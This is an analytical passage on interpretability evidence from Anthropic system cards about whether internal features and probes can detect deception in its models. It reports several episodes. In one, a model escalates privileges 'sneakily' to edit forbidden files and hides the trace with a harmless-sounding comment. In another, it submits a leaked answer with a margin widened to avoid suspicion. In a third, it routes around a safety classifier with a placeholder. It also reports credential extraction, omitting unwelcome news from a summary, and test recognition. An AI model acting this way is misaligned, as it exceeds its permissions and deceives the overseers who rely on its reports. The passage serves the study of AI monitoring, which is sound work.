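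Another flagged case shows why feature labels need to be interpreted carefully. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model considered doing this, although emptying the files was a valid solution and deceived nobody.

The system card gives no AUROC for this monitoring, and one would be hard to calculate because the team reviewed only transcripts that the features had flagged. They therefore can't tell how much misbehaviour the features missed. The results show that such a monitor can find real problems, but not how reliable it is.

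In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering the model to strengthen this feature made it much less likely to look for credentials, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the behaviour, because the model never considered the risky approach. A high score on such a feature may therefore mean either that the model is about to misbehave or that it is about to decline.

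To find out where the misbehaviour came from, Anthropic also cut transcripts off just before a bad action and let both the pretrained model and the fully trained one continue them. Cheating on tasks was among the behaviours that increased most by the end of training, while deception and concealment fell modestly. So, in this test at least, learning to cheat didn't make the model more inclined to deceive. But the transcripts began with the trained model's own work, which may have made the pretrained model more likely to misbehave too.

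### Two cover-ups and an omission

The same system card describes two episodes from internal use of earlier versions of Mythos Preview. They come closer to strategic deception than anything discussed so far.

In the first case, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, called the method "sneaky", and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It gave a harmless reason for this in a code comment, saying it would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the clean-up commands.

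Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. It described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details, so its phrases are better evidence of the activations' general subject than of a specific thought.

In the second case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a query that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and for avoiding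 suspicion were active as it did so.

The second case fits the definition of strategic deception well. The model considered how its answer would look to someone else and changed it to prevent a particular suspicion. Nobody had asked it to do this, and there was no trigger or role to play. But the model was only trying to get through a task, which is much less than pursuing a hidden aim across many conversations. It also reasoned about the cover-up in writing, so anyone reading the transcript could have caught it. The internal features match the text in these cases, but they don't show that the method would work if the text showed no sign of deception.

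A third episode is more informative on that point. A safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted this, then left a placeholder for the setting and a comment telling the user to add it. Several features for secrecy and evasion became active as it wrote the comment, though the text didn't mention concealment. However, the verbalizer's output described the model as considering the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

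There is also some evidence about omission, which a probe for false statements can't be expected to catch. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about Anthropic's document of that name, reports that Anthropic gave the model fake search results saying the company had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left this out of its summary for the user and said that interpretability research was progressing in interesting ways. Anthropic's analysis found that the model internally represented the omission as a form of concealment or deception. The researchers staged the situation but didn't tell the model to hide anything.

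All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models, chose which episodes to publish, and has an interest in showing both that its models are safe and that its tools for looking inside them work. Publishing such embarrassing cover-ups counts in its favour, but outsiders can't examine the activations or count the cases in which the same features were active for no good reason. Anthropic says it hasn't seen this cover-up behaviour in the final version of Mythos Preview. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately, together made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found no cases of the model evading oversight, but it would also have found none if the model were good at evading oversight.

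### Recognising a test

Recognising a test could work much like a backdoor trigger, so Anthropic's study of test recognition in Mythos Preview is relevant even where the model deceived nobody. In simulated audits, the model showed signs of recognising the test in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without mentioning it. Anthropic found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work.

If the model's recognition that it is being tested were as salient as the sleeper agent's trigger, a simple probe should find it easily. Anthropic built one from the difference in mean activations between prompts that announced a test and prompts that described the same situation without the announcement. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer. The verbalizer may be at fault, since there are no known correct answers to check either method against, but the result is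 far from the clean separation that probes achieved on sleeper agents in 2024.

Anthropic then suppressed directions related to test recognition in an early version of the model and repeated the audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should have exposed much more misbehaviour. The result is mildly reassuring about this model, but it also means that the experiment found no hidden deception that Anthropic could use to test a probe.
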